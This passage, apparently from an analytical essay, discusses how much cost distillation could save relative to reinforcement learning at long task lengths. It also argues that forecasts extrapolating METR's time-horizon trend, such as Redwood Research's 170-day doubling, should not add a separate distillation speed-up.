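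Distillation could also save the most at those lengths, if it works there. If RL cost six times as much as pre-training, replacing it with nearly free distillation would save about 86% of the combined cost, compared with about 6% for R1. However, the experiments with agents cover much shorter tasks, so the evidence that a student can learn from a teacher is weakest at those lengths.

Forecasts that extrapolate METR's time horizon need no separate correction for past distillation, because the trend already includes whatever distillation contributed to the models. Redwood Research, for example, extended a trend in which the length of tasks that models could complete doubled every 170 days. Adding a speed-up for distillation to that forecast would count the same benefit twice, unless there is reason to think distillation's contribution will grow.
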